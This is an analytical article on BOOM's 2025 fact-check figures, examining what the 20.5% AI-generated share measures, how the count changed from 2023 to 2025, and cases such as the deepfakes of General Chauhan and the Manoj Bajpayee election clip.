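# The AI-generated share of BOOM's 2025 fact-checks, and what it measures

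## BOOM, its annual report and how fact-checking works

BOOM is an Indian fact-checking organisation based in Mumbai. In 2025 it published 1,067 fact-checks, articles that test a circulating claim and give a verdict on it. Of these, 219 (20.5%) dealt with AI-generated content, meaning images, video, audio or text made or altered with generative AI, up from 8.35% in 2024. Both percentages come from Archis Chowdhury's *BOOM Annual Report 2025*, which BOOM published on 29 January 2026 with the subtitle "The Year AI Disinformation Went Mainstream".

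The 20.5% is a share of the 1,067 articles that BOOM's newsroom chose to write. It does not measure how much of the false content in India, or of everything online, came from AI tools. Those would be measures of prevalence, the proportion of AI-generated items among all items of a given kind that people post or see, whether or not anyone checks them. To estimate prevalence, a researcher needs a sample of posts that nobody picked for looking suspicious, whereas fact-checkers pick claims because they are spreading and may do harm. Chowdhury correctly describes the figure as a proportion of "all debunked content", but concludes that synthetic media has become "a primary instrument of influence". A count of articles cannot establish that claim, because it concerns audiences and effects.

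### The terms

AI-generated content is the broadest label used here, covering both partly altered and wholly synthetic material. Chowdhury's cases include an AI-generated video of a young man pleading for his life, which people shared as footage of a Hindu victim in Bangladesh.

A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered video or audio in which a real person appears to say or do something they did not. After Operation Sindoor, India's military action against Pakistan in May 2025, deepfakes circulated in which General Anil Chauhan, India's most senior military officer, appeared to make false admissions about the conflict.

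A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person. In a well-known American example from January 2024, an automated phone call imitated Joe Biden's voice to urge New Hampshire voters to skip the state's primary. Forgers often lay a cloned voice over genuine video, which makes the result a deepfake too.

AI slop is synthetic material that people mass-produce cheaply to attract engagement. Chowdhury defines it as low-quality filler whose only purpose is to game social media algorithms, and says it tends to show bizarre or surreal scenes. One example is a set of AI-generated images that put the footballer Lionel Messi and Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai at the Maha Kumbh, a Hindu pilgrimage festival held in Prayagraj in early 2025. These images show real people, as deepfakes do, but BOOM classifies them as slop because of how and why people make them.

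Out-of-context content is genuine footage presented with a false date, place or meaning. It can be made without AI. For example, people passed off a video of a dog attack in Thailand as one from Rohini, in Delhi, to make the local administration look incompetent. The other 848 fact-checks of 2025 include cases like this, along with cropped clips and forged letters.

The labels overlap. The video of the young man was synthetic and also carried a false location, and BOOM counted it as AI-generated. Of these terms, Chowdhury's report defines only "slop", so readers have to infer from the examples exactly what counts as "AI-generated".

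### The organisation

BOOM started in 2014 as a broad investigative journalism project and turned to fact-checking in November 2016, according to its *About Us* page. The for-profit company Outcue Media Private Limited owns it. The fullest outside description of BOOM is a November 2023 assessment by the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which certifies fact-checkers. In its application, BOOM told the IFCN that its founder, Govindraj Ethiraj, ran the organisation, that Jency Jacob was managing editor, and that the newsroom had 30 employees, including fact-checkers, video producers and verification trainers.

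BOOM publishes in English, Hindi and Bangla (Bengali), and has also run local sites for Bangladesh and Myanmar. Its three languages cover a modest part of what Indians read and forward. According to Meta's *Expanding Our Third-Party Fact Checking Program in India* (2022), the company's 11 Indian partners together covered 15 regional languages.

The denominator is 1,067 fact-checks for 2025, or about 20 a week, but Chowdhury does not state which language editions it includes. BOOM told the IFCN in 2023 that it wrote about 38 fact-checks a week across English, Hindi and Bangla, which would come to nearly 2,000 a year. Output may have fallen since then, or the 2023 figure may have counted versions of one story in different languages separately.

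Much of BOOM's money comes from the platforms whose content it checks. BOOM lists its sources of income as social platforms, contract work, training and media production. It names Facebook and Mohalla Tech, the company behind the Indian social network ShareChat, as two organisations that each supplied more than 5% of its revenue in the financial year 2022–23. In 2018 BOOM became the first Indian newsroom to join Facebook's third-party fact-checking programme, in which the company, now called Meta, pays outside organisations to review and rate posts.

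That programme has since become less secure. Meta ended it in the United States in January 2025 in favour of Community Notes, a system in which users write the corrections. The programme continues elsewhere, and a year later Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reported that Meta had renewed many contracts outside the United States to the end of 2026, often at significantly lower pay. The Wire relayed a report in The Hindu that Meta was cutting partners' fees in India by between a third and a half for six months, and that smaller organisations might lay off staff. Meta has also been testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries as a possible replacement for professional fact-checking, and its own oversight board has urged it to keep both, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). The reported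 Indian cuts came after the year that BOOM's report covers, so they do not affect the 20.5%. They could well affect the figure for 2026, since a smaller staff writes fewer articles and has to be more selective.

The IFCN is part of the Poynter Institute, an American journalism organisation. Besides certifying fact-checkers, it holds conferences and deals with technology companies over project funding, as The India Forum's *With Meta Pulling the Plug, are Indian Fact-Checkers at Risk?* explains. Certification has commercial value because Facebook recruited its partners from certified organisations. IFCN's *The commitments of the Code of Principles* limits signatory status to legally registered organisations that regularly publish non-partisan reports on public claims. BOOM obtained certification in 2018 and applied again in September 2023. The assessor, Kanchan Kaur, sent one item back because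 the application's contact links did not work, then approved it on 16 November 2023. BOOM's *Methodology* describes the organisation as certified.

Two IFCN criteria affect the annual figure. At least 75% of a signatory's fact-checks must concern issues that could affect the welfare of individuals or the public, and a signatory must select claims "based primarily on the reach and importance of the claims". A certified fact-checker therefore may not draw a representative sample. This is sensible for a newsroom with limited staff, but it means that the resulting archive is not designed to measure how common anything is.

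### From claim to verdict

BOOM's staff find claims to check by watching the news and social media, especially the public statements of politicians and others in authority, and readers tag BOOM in posts they doubt. In BOOM's *What's in a Click*, a fact-checker recalls learning of the 2025 AI-generated leopard sightings in Lucknow from social media clips in which a boy in the back of a police van admitted he had used AI tools.

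Suspicious messages also reach BOOM through its tipline, a WhatsApp number to which anyone can forward them. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them, so a fact-checker cannot monitor private chats the way it monitors public posts and depends on what users choose to send. BOOM says the tipline receives thousands of serious queries a week.

Meta also sends its fact-checking partners a queue of posts to review that its software has flagged as possibly misleading, as GZERO Media's *Meta kills fact-checking operation* outlines. The claims a BOOM journalist sees have therefore already been filtered, partly by readers and partly by Meta's software.

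Many tips do not lead to a verdict. *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (Shahi and Hale, 2025) examined 580 text messages sent to tiplines run by members of Ekta, a consortium of six Indian fact-checking organisations. Fact-checkers had rated 105 of the claims false, 33 partially false and 58 true. The remaining 384, about two-thirds, were out of scope, inconclusive or in need of more information. The study excluded images, audio and video, and it predates today's AI video tools, so it is evidence of how tips are handled but not of anything about AI.

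BOOM then chooses which claims to check by asking whether a claim is newsworthy, whether it affects many people, and whether it is provocative or sensitive enough to cause harm if left alone. BOOM's January 2025 newsletter, *How Do We Really Fact-Check Stories*, adds that the post must make a direct claim rather than express an opinion, and that staff look at its shares, views and forwards. They also ask whether the investigation has produced information that "completely debunks the claim". That test could matter a good deal for AI, because a clip that looks synthetic may never become an article if nobody can prove that it is. However, BOOM also undertakes to say openly when it can neither prove nor disprove something. Indicator reports that at the French news agency AFP, where a researcher worked as a fact-checker for 18 months, the team also left some claims unchecked because it could not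 find definitive evidence or did not have the time.

A case from January 2026 shows how a fact-checker verifies images. After a demolition near Manikarnika Ghat, on the riverfront in Varanasi, a collage of five images showing a crumbling temple and damaged idols spread online. Prominent politicians shared it. Yogi Adityanath, the chief minister of Uttar Pradesh, dismissed the viral visuals as fake, and police cited two of the images in a formal complaint. BOOM's *The Year AI Disinformation Scaled* describes how the fact-checker Shivam Bhardwaj used archived Google Street View images and older YouTube videos shot from a neighbouring ghat to work out where the shrine in those two images had stood. Sand and soil now covered the spot. A local reporter at the site and residents confirmed the demolition. The verdict was that the two images were authentic and a shrine had been demolished, but that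 several images opposition leaders had shared were old or unrelated.

BOOM generally starts by tracing the claim to its origin. For a picture, staff run a reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies online and often settles out-of-context cases by itself, since the original turns up with its real date and place. A wholly synthetic clip may have no original, which is one reason AI cases need additional methods. Staff then contact the person the claim is about, or their office, search public records and data, and consult experts who are willing to speak on the record. The finished article links to its evidence. By the standard in BOOM's newsletter, it should also rest on at least two independent sources and name the tools and search terms, so that a reader can repeat the work. In the 2021 tipline data, Shahi and Hale found an average of 2.92 days between the first tip and the published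 fact-check, with about 94% of claims completed within four days.

After publishing an article, BOOM sends it to the tipline users who asked and labels matching posts on Meta's platforms. It also adds a ClaimReview tag, which lets Google show the claim and the fact-checker's name in search results. If BOOM discovers a mistake, it corrects the article and adds a notice. As BOOM stresses, it cannot itself remove a post or reduce its distribution, but Meta treats a "false" rating as a signal to show a post to fewer people. Indicator notes that Meta has not disclosed how this works.

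The annual report counts the articles this process produces. A collage of five images can yield one fact-check. An AI-generated picture that hardly anyone saw adds as much to the 219 as a deepfake forwarded to ten thousand WhatsApp groups, if BOOM published one article on each.

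## BOOM's counts from 2023 to 2025

The AI share of BOOM's fact-checks barely changed between 2023 and 2024, rising from 8.2% to 8.4%. Chowdhury reports 97 AI fact-checks in 2023, 108 in 2024 and 219 in 2025, but gives the total number of fact-checks only for 2025. The other totals are from BOOM's earlier annual reports. Nidhi Jacob's *Muslims Top Target Of Mis/Disinformation For Third Year In A Row* (January 2024) gives 1,190 for 2023, and *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Misinformation Peaked In 2024* (2025) gives 1,291 for 2024.

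| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fact-checks | 1,190 | 1,291 | 1,067 |
| AI fact-checks | 97 | 108 | 219 |
| Other fact-checks | 1,093 | 1,183 | 848 |
| AI share | 8.2% | 8.4% | 20.5% |

The number of AI fact-checks rose 11% between 2023 and 2024, which BOOM described as part of a significant rise. But BOOM also published about 8% more fact-checks overall that year. If the AI share had stayed the same as in 2023, BOOM would have published about 105 AI fact-checks in 2024, three fewer than it did.

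The headline of that report, from early January 2025, was that AI misinformation had "peaked" in 2024. BOOM presumably meant that the count was the highest so far, since a peak can only be identified after the count falls. BOOM then published 21 AI fact-checks in January 2025, up from a previous monthly record of 13 (BOOM, *January 2025 Marks Sharpest Rise In AI Disinfo In A Single Month*, 2025).

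### More AI fact-checks and fewer others

The number of AI fact-checks roughly doubled, from 108 in 2024 to 219 in 2025. The AI share grew more, to about 2.45 times its 2024 level, because the number of other fact-checks fell from 1,183 to 848.

The AI share rose both because BOOM published more AI fact-checks and because it published fewer others. If BOOM had published its 219 AI fact-checks in 2025 but kept the others at the previous year's 1,183, the AI share would have been 219 out of 1,402, or 15.6%. If AI fact-checks had stayed at 108 while the others fell to 848, the share would have been 108 out of 956, or 11.3%. The fall in other fact-checks alone would therefore have raised the share by about three percentage points from 8.4% in 2024.

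This method's result depends on which number changes first. Of the 12.2-point rise, the extra AI fact-checks account for 7.3 points if their number changes first and 9.2 if it changes second.

Using odds, the number of AI fact-checks divided by the number of others, avoids the problem. BOOM published one AI fact-check for every 11 others in 2024 and one for every 3.9 in 2025, so the odds rose by a factor of 2.83. That factor is the 2025-to-2024 ratio of AI fact-checks (219/108, or 2.03) multiplied by the 2024-to-2025 ratio of others (1,183/848, or 1.40). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, 0.71 + 0.33 = 1.04, and the order no longer matters. On this scale, 68% of the rise comes from more AI fact-checks and 32% from fewer others.

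This arithmetic doesn't account for a possible link between the growth in AI fact-checks and the fall in the others. A newsroom has limited hours, so a fact-checker who spends a day on a synthetic video can't spend it on a mislabelled old one. Forgers may also have generated new clips where they would once have reused old footage. In either case, the growth in AI fact-checks would have caused some of the fall in the others.

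### The election year

India's 2024 general election may well explain why BOOM published so many more non-AI fact-checks that year. BOOM counted 307 fact-checks on the election and 40 on later state elections in Maharashtra, Haryana, Jharkhand, and Jammu and Kashmir, for a total of 347. For 2025, Chowdhury counts 109 on state elections, 77 on Bihar and 32 on Delhi. Election fact-checks therefore fell by 238, while BOOM's total fell by 224.

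The close match is partly a coincidence. Non-AI fact-checks fell by 335, and this drop, not the fall in the total, needs explaining. The total fell by only 224 because BOOM published 111 more AI fact-checks.

Few of the election fact-checks involved AI. BOOM reports 12 such cases for the general election, and Chowdhury reports nine deepfakes for Bihar. If there were no others, non-AI election fact-checks fell by 235, about 70% of the drop, which leaves about 100 to explain in some other way. There was at least one other AI case. During the Delhi campaign, the Aam Aadmi Party posted an AI clip of a palatial residence supposedly planned for Prime Minister Narendra Modi. A handful of such cases would not change these estimates much.

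The election matters less for the AI share than for the totals. Leaving election fact-checks out of both years, and using the same counts of AI cases, gives:

| Excluding elections | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All fact-checks | 944 | 958 |
| AI fact-checks | 96 | 210 |
| AI share | 10.2% | 21.9% |

The share still more than doubles. Outside elections, BOOM published about as many fact-checks as before, with roughly 114 more on AI and 100 fewer on everything else. The general election pulled the 2024 share down because people mostly misled voters by other means. Of the 258 election fact-checks from March to May 2024 that Jacob analyzed, 111 involved old or unrelated images and videos, and only 12 involved AI.

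The 2023 figures are a less conclusive test. There was no general election that year either, yet BOOM published 1,093 non-AI fact-checks, 245 more than in 2025. This suggests that the count need not be low in a year without a general election. However, nine states voted in 2023, and Jacob links 305 fact-checks to Indian politics and attributes them mainly to those elections. The war between Israel and Hamas added 111 from October, so it's hard to say what an ordinary year looks like for BOOM.

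All of these subtractions depend on topic counts that may not be reliable. BOOM can file one article under several topics. For example, a fact-check of a forged letter in which the Delhi politician Arvind Kejriwal asks for special treatment for Muslim voters could count as both election and communal disinformation. If some articles appear in both the 307 and the 40, their sum of 347 is too high. BOOM also counted nearly 50 fact-checks in the 307 that it published well after the general election, because the claims were still circulating. Chowdhury does not say whether the 109 also includes such late fact-checks.

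### Most of the rise came after June

BOOM's monthly reports for January to June 2025 show that the AI share varied widely. January's 21 AI fact-checks included seven on images of celebrities at the Maha Kumbh and five on wildfires in Los Angeles. The number fell to eight in February, according to BOOM's *Maha Kumbh Dominates Misinformation In Jan And Feb* (2025), and rose to ten in March, according to its *Nagpur Communal Violence Dominates False Claims in March* (2025).

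In April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Kashmir, and old footage spread widely on social media. BOOM's *Pahalgam Attack Triggers Surge in Disinformation In April* (2025) lists six AI fact-checks out of 99, a lower share than in 2024. In May, India and Pakistan fought for four days. BOOM's *Recycled Footage And AI Fueled Operation Sindoor Disinfo* (2025) reports that 69 of that month's 101 fact-checks concerned the conflict and only 13 involved AI. BOOM's *Iran-Israel Conflict Drives Misinformation Surge In June 2025* (2025) lists 15 AI fact-checks for June.

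Subtracting these six months from the annual figures gives the second half of the year.

| 2025 | All fact-checks | AI fact-checks | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 89 | 21 | 23.6% |
| February | 94 | 8 | 8.5% |
| March | 89 | 10 | 11.2% |
| April | 99 | 6 | 6.1% |
| May | 101 | 13 | 12.9% |
| June | 92 | 15 | 16.3% |
| January to June | 564 | 73 | 12.9% |
| July to December (by subtraction) | 503 | 146 | 29.0% |

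If the monthly and annual counts follow the same rules, the AI share was about 13% in the first half of the year and 29% in the second. BOOM averaged 24 AI fact-checks a month from July onwards, more than in its record month of January. The annual share of 20.5% averages two quite different periods, and Chowdhury's subtitle about the year AI disinformation "went mainstream" fits the second half much better.

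Similar counts in the reports on two topics suggest that the subtraction is sound. The January and February reports give 12 and 19 fact-checks on the Delhi election, for a total of 31, and Chowdhury gives 32 for the year. The same two reports give seven and four AI fact-checks on the Maha Kumbh, for a total of 11, and Chowdhury also gives 11.

The number of AI fact-checks doubled between the two halves, from 73 to 146, while the number of others fell from 491 to 357. The general election can't explain this fall, and the year's elections should, if anything, have raised the number, because Bihar's in November accounted for far more fact-checks than Delhi's had. A quieter news period may be part of the explanation, since the first half had an unusual run of events that produce mislabelled footage, including two armed conflicts and a plane crash.

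There was no sign in the first five months of 2025 that AI clips were replacing old footage. BOOM's monthly percentages imply that about half of its fact-checks from January to May dealt with old or unrelated material, compared with 40.7% in 2024. The wording of the category varies a little between reports, so I would not read much into the increase, but the share certainly didn't decline. Chowdhury gives no equivalent figure for the full year, so it is unclear whether AI clips replaced old footage in the later months, when the AI share jumped.

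BOOM may also have published less because its capacity shrank. Its output fell from about 108 fact-checks a month in 2024 to 94 in the first half of 2025 and 84 in the second. Fact-checking organizations in general are short of money. *At GlobalFact, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*, by PolitiFact's Louis Jacobson (2026), describes an annual conference that met amid financial difficulties. But BOOM's annual reports don't give staff numbers, so there is no direct evidence that a smaller staff caused the decline.

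The growth in AI fact-checks also has several possible causes. People may have shared more synthetic clips, BOOM may have become more eager to check them, or better detection may have let it finish cases it would once have dropped. A changing mix of topics is unlikely to be the full explanation, because AI's share also seems to have grown within war coverage. When BOOM studied 100 false claims about the Israel–Hamas war in late 2023, 4% used wholly AI-made videos and 2% used deepfakes. In June 2025 it published 32 fact-checks on the conflict between Israel and Iran. Nearly half of that month's 15 AI cases were among them, so roughly one in five of the 32 involved AI, though these numbers are small.

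### Comparability of the annual reports

Under the stated rule for 2023 and 2024, the totals count fact-checks in English, Hindi and Bangla but leave out Hindi and Bangla translations of English stories. Chowdhury does not state a rule for 2025. If that year's total of 1,067 includes translations, BOOM's original output fell much further than the table shows, and the AI share could be too high or too low, depending on whether BOOM translates AI stories more or less often than others.

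It probably does not include them. BOOM's February and March reports describe their totals of 94 and 89 as "original" fact-checks, and the other monthly totals are similar. Twelve months at that rate would be about 1,100.

The 2023 total of 1,190 comes to 23 fact-checks a week, so the 38 a week that BOOM reported to the IFCN that year most likely included translations. If the 2025 total included translations in the same proportion, BOOM would have written only about 640 original fact-checks in the whole year, but it had already written 564 by the end of June.

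The February and March reports add Tamil to the usual three languages, while the January, May and June reports do not mention it. The 2025 total may therefore include a few original Tamil articles with no counterpart in 2024.

BOOM has not published its rule for including an article in the AI count. For 2024, it counted "AI-related fabricated misinformation", while Chowdhury describes the 219 as content that "was AI-generated". The difference may be only wording, since Chowdhury also puts 97, 108 and 219 in a single series and calls them all AI-related. BOOM has kept a database of its fact-checks since 2021. Jacob lists seven fields that staff fill in for each claim, such as its medium, target and theme, but none is specifically about AI.

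This matters most for partly altered material. After the Pahalgam attack, for example, social media users used AI tools to make a real photo of a victim and his wife more dramatic by adding tears and what looked like a pool of blood. A few years ago someone would have done this in ordinary editing software, and BOOM would have called it a manipulated photo. As AI features spread through such software, the AI count can rise even if people alter no more photos than before.

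The reports also contain small errors. BOOM gives the 2024 share as 8.35%, but 108 divided by 1,291 is 8.37%. Jacob gives the 305 political fact-checks of 2023 as 28.2% of the total, but they are 25.6% of 1,190. The January 2025 report gives the number of AI fact-checks on the Maha Kumbh as four in one place and seven in another, and the types of AI content in the June report add up to 16 rather than 15. These errors are far too small to explain the rise from 108 to 219, but they are a reason not to rely on the decimal places.

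### Why a confidence interval does not help much

The usual formula for a proportion gives 95% confidence intervals of roughly 18% to 23% for 2025 and 7% to 10% for 2024. The intervals are far apart, so random variation is a poor explanation for the rise, but they show little else.

A confidence interval measures the uncertainty that comes from drawing a random sample from a larger population. BOOM counted all of its fact-checks, so the 20.5% has no sampling error as a description of BOOM's own output. A confidence interval also doesn't capture the effect of BOOM deliberately choosing which claims to check.

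The AI share of BOOM's fact-checks rose from about 13% in the first half of 2025 to 29% in the second, and both figures fall outside the interval of 18% to 23%. The articles are also not independent, since a single event such as the Maha Kumbh can produce a batch of similar AI images. The interval therefore can't be treated as a range for a constant chance that each new fact-check in 2025 was about AI.

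The interval also does not account for labeling errors. Its margin of 2.4 points corresponds to about 26 articles. If BOOM had classified 26 partly altered images as ordinary manipulation, the share would have dropped to about 18%, the bottom of the interval, without any change in what people posted.

### No count yet for 2026

There is no BOOM figure for 2026. In early June 2026, the newest item on BOOM's research page was Chowdhury's report from January, and the page listed no monthly reports after the one for June 2025.

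BOOM covered the spring elections in West Bengal, Assam, Tamil Nadu, Kerala and Puducherry. In *Assembly Polls 2026*, Hera Rizwan (2026) writes that misinformation grew more sophisticated with the use of AI "at scale", but does not give the number of election fact-checks or the AI share. The examples include AI-generated images, such as a security-camera image of a former BJP member of parliament at a rival party's office and pictures of Modi on the campaign trail, as well as a Bangladeshi video passed off as police violence in West Bengal, an old clip of a Holi celebration and a forged magazine cover.

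Rizwan cites one count, from the Dutch foundation DAHRD, which found at least 432 AI-generated posts about the Assam election on Facebook and Instagram between November 2025 and early April 2026. DAHRD counted posts rather than fact-checks, and calculating the AI-generated share would require the total number of election posts.

When BOOM publishes a figure for 2026, the second half of 2025 will be a better baseline than the full year. An AI share of 25%, for instance, would be higher than the 20.5% for all of 2025 but lower than the 29% for July to December.

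## What the AI-generated cases were

Chowdhury names two main groups among the 219 AI-generated cases. AI slop accounts for 78 fact-checks, and a campaign of deepfakes against prominent Indians accounts for 45. Together these are 123 cases, or 56%. The other 96 cases, more than in either group, have no label.

### The named groups and the remainder

Of the 78 slop fact-checks, Chowdhury identifies 11 on the Maha Kumbh and 14 on animals and natural disasters, and gives no subject for the other 53. The Kumbh cases include celebrities who never attended and a giant snake that supposedly frightened the pilgrims. The animal cases include a drunk man petting a Bengal tiger, a stray dog guarding a homeless girl and elephants saving other animals. Four showed animal attacks, such as a fake security-camera clip of a tiger attacking a man in Maharashtra.

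The slop label is hard to apply because it depends on motive, and a fact-checker who examines a picture usually can't find out why someone made it. BOOM's *Maha Kumbh 2025* (2025), a video roundup, covers celebrity images and an AI-generated picture of a man whom posts falsely called a terrorist named Ayub Khan. Since BOOM's monthly reports also list 11 AI fact-checks on the festival, the fact-check of that picture is probably among the 11 that Chowdhury classifies as slop, although the picture looks more like an accusation than filler.

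Of the 45 fact-checks on the deepfake campaign, 22 concerned military leaders. The other 23 presumably concerned the politicians and news anchors whom Chowdhury also names as targets, including Prime Minister Narendra Modi, Home Minister Amit Shah and the journalists Ravish Kumar and Palki Sharma.

The figure of 96 for the remainder assumes that no article is in both groups. Chowdhury calls the campaign a "separate subset", so this is probably right, and any overlap would make the remainder larger. Some of its contents can be inferred from cases that BOOM describes elsewhere:

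- up to nine deepfakes from the Bihar election, if BOOM did not also count them in the campaign
- about seven AI cases from the June war between Israel and Iran
- a deepfake of Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, admitting defeat, which can't belong to a group defined by Indian targets
- the synthetic video of the supposed Hindu victim in Bangladesh, the Aam Aadmi Party's clip of a palace for Modi, and the retouched photo from Pahalgam

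That comes to about 20 articles, which leaves roughly 75 without a published description. Scams may account for a large part of these. BOOM counted 26 AI fact-checks on investment and health scams in 2024, but Chowdhury gives no number for 2025. If scams continued at the same rate, they would make up about a quarter of the 75, but this is a guess.

The deepfake campaign alone can't explain why AI fact-checks doubled in the second half of 2025. Even if all 45 campaign cases came after June, BOOM would still have published 101 other AI fact-checks in those six months, well above the first half's total of 73. Some of the campaign cases probably came earlier, because in May BOOM was already debunking videos of Modi and his ministers apologising to Pakistan. So slop, the unlabelled cases or both must have increased too.

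### Why the 2024 categories do not match

BOOM also sorted its 108 AI cases of 2024 by format and topic. It counted 41 voice clones, 39 images, and 28 deepfake videos and audio clips. It listed only the three largest topic groups.

| Year | Sorted by | Groups | Cases left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Format | Voice clones 41, images 39, deepfakes 28 | 0 |
| 2024 | Topic | Investment scams 14, health scams 12, general election 12 | 70 |
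| 2025 | Purpose or campaign | AI slop 78, deepfake campaign 45 | 96 |

The investment scams typically used the face and voice of someone people associate with money. In one, Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman appeared to announce a government partnership with a cryptocurrency platform called Quantum Trade. Others used the industrialists Mukesh Ambani and Gautam Adani. Most of the health scams were sponsored Facebook videos in which celebrities or politicians seemed to endorse a diabetes cure. The makers cropped genuine footage and added a cloned voice. The election cases included a synthetic phone call in which the politician Swati Maliwal seemed to describe an assault to the YouTuber Dhruv Rathee.

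The 28 deepfakes counted in 2024 covered all subjects, but the 45 counted in 2025 came from one campaign, so the two figures don't show that deepfakes increased by 60%. The 2025 total for deepfakes of every kind must be higher than 45, but Chowdhury doesn't give it. BOOM also distinguished only loosely between deepfakes and voice clones. It calls the Sitharaman video a deepfake and says in the next sentence that someone made it with voice cloning, so the clip could have been counted as either. Many of the military deepfakes of 2025 were also genuine speeches with a cloned voice on top, which BOOM might have counted as voice clones under the 2024 scheme.

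There is no count of slop for 2024 either, although BOOM was already checking similar material. The cricketer Virat Kohli was the most frequent target of AI misinformation that year, with six fact-checks. One concerned an AI-generated image of him at the inauguration of the Ram Temple, which closely resembles the celebrity images from the Maha Kumbh a year later. Other fakes advertised casino and betting apps, and one showed him demanding the death penalty in a notorious criminal case. BOOM could have split these between slop, scams and politics if it had used such categories in 2024.

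The clearest change from 2024 to 2025 was the increase in fakes of military officers. Officers were the subject of at least 22 fact-checks in 2025, one in ten of the AI total. BOOM's account of 2024 lists politicians, business leaders, actors, athletes and news anchors, but no military officers. BOOM did not publish a full list of targets for that year, so there may have been a few officers, but probably far fewer than 22.

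### Shah Rukh Khan at the Maha Kumbh

In early February 2025, two pictures circulated that appeared to show the Bollywood actor Shah Rukh Khan at the festival with the American wrestlers Ronda Rousey and Roman Reigns. The caption named only the three people, the festival and the place. Das (2025) wrote in *AI Photos Viral As Shah Rukh Khan With WWE Wrestlers* that many people believed the pictures were real. The article attributes the pictures to "social media users", links to one post and gives no figures for views or shares.

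Das found no credible report of the meeting, and an AI-image detector gave both pictures a score above 80%. The verdict was "false". No one in the pictures does anything discreditable, and the caption has no political message.

Later that month, another fake showed Elon Musk and Mukesh Ambani setting up shops at the festival. Alphonso (2025), in *AI Videos Viral Claiming Sundar Pichai, Messi Attend Maha Kumbh*, describes this item and the Pichai and Messi items as videos, but the annual report calls the Pichai and Messi items images. Because of this small discrepancy, readers can't safely count the 2025 cases by format from the annual report's wording.

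### General Chauhan and the seven jets

On 25 July 2025 General Anil Chauhan, then Chief of Defence Staff, spoke at a seminar in New Delhi, and the news agency ANI streamed the speech live. Within four days, users on X and Facebook were sharing a version in which Chauhan seemed to say that India had lost seven fighter jets during Operation Sindoor, and that it had asked for a ceasefire because of a peaceful "Hindu ideology".

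In *Video Of CDS Gen Anil Chauhan Admitting 7 Jet Losses To Pakistan*, Chowdhury (2025) compared the clip with ANI's footage and found that someone had inserted synthetic sentences between genuine ones. BOOM rated the claim false. As with the Kumbh pictures, the article names the platforms but gives no measure of how many people saw the video.

The fake exaggerated a real admission. Chauhan had already acknowledged that India lost aircraft in the conflict, but had told Bloomberg that Pakistan's claim of six was incorrect. The forger supplied a specific number, one higher than Pakistan's, and added the request for a ceasefire. Viewers who remembered the real admission had some reason to find the fake one plausible.

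Forgers targeted Chauhan at least twice more that year. On 26 August the general gave an address in Mhow, Madhya Pradesh, and two days later BOOM debunked a version with a new voice track in which he appeared to call Pakistan's army superior (Alphonso, *No, CDS General Anil Chauhan Did Not Say Pakistan’s Army Is Superior*, 2025). *Video Of CDS Chauhan Accusing BJP Of Misusing Army Is Altered* (Das, 2025) debunked a November clip that turned another Chauhan speech into an attack on Modi for misusing the army. Chauhan therefore probably accounts for three or more of the 22 fact-checks on military leaders, so the fakes targeted fewer than 22 people.

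### Manoj Bajpayee and the Bihar election

Bihar voted on 6 and 11 November 2025, and the count was due on 14 November. In mid-October, a video of just over a minute showed the actor Manoj Bajpayee meeting a series of people who told him that Tejashwi Yadav would form the state's next government on counting day. Bajpayee seemed to agree. Yadav led the Rashtriya Janata Dal (RJD), the main party in the alliance opposing Bihar's government.

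The video was originally a November 2023 Amazon Prime advertisement in which strangers stop Bajpayee to recommend shows. Alphonso (2025), in *Video Of Manoj Bajpayee Endorsing RJD Is Edited With AI*, found that someone had replaced the dialogue with synthetic speech. According to Alt News, another Indian fact-checker, the images had also been changed to show Yadav's campaign slides on Bajpayee's phone.

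People shared the clip on X and Facebook. Alt News traced one post to a parody account in Yadav's name. Bajpayee replied to the post on 16 October, denying any link with a political party and calling the video a fake. BOOM rated it false the next day. The video carried a "spoof" label, but in small type at the bottom of the frame, where Alphonso thought viewers could easily miss it. BOOM's verdict doesn't depend on whether the video started as a joke or as campaign material, and it may have been either.

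This clip may or may not be among the nine Bihar deepfakes. Chowdhury describes the nine as deepfakes of political leaders and then mentions Bajpayee as an additional target, so the total may be ten. Either way, AI accounted for a small share of the 77 fact-checks on Bihar. False claims of "vote theft" alone accounted for 16. A review of 2025 by the news site The Quint likewise lists communal rumours, foreign videos passed off as Bihar protests, and fake manifestos as the main types of falsehood about the state.

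Some Bihar deepfakes also seem to belong to the campaign against Indian leaders. In late November, clips showed Palki Sharma and another anchor, Shiv Aroor, reporting that politicians from Bihar's ruling alliance had sent money to the Pakistani party PTI. BOOM tagged Chowdhury's *AI Clips Claim Indian Anchors Reported Bihar NDA Leaders Backed Pakistan’s PTI* (2025) under "Bihar Elections", but its investigation of the campaign covers the same clips. *Video Of Nitish Kumar Claiming Modi Planned Pahalgam, Delhi Blast* (Chowdhury, 2025) covers another fake, in which Nitish Kumar, Bihar's chief minister, accused Modi and Shah of planning the Pahalgam attack and a bombing in Delhi to help their alliance. Because of this overlap, adding the nine to the 45 could count some articles twice. BOOM published both fact-checks after the votes were counted, so "election" here refers to their subject.

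### The evidence for a coordinated campaign

On 1 December 2025, BOOM made its case for coordination in *How AI-Driven Deepfakes Are Fueling Disinformation Against India On X* (Rebelo, Alphonso and Chowdhury, 2025). They wrote that a cluster of X accounts had been posting deepfakes, fake quotes and bogus letters about India since the Pahalgam attack, and named four as frequent sources: @InsiderWB, @Baba_Thoka, @Hawkss_eye and @abubakarqassam.

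They cited several kinds of evidence. Seemingly unrelated accounts amplified the same material quickly and at about the same time. Some users posed as Indians, with the national flag and political slogans on their profiles, but a new X feature that shows an account's location placed them in Pakistan. Accounts often deleted posts after someone exposed them, and a few central accounts regularly cleared their history. Pamposh Raina, who heads the Deepfakes Analysis Unit, which helps Indian fact-checkers with synthetic media, also noticed Urdu words in the cloned voices.

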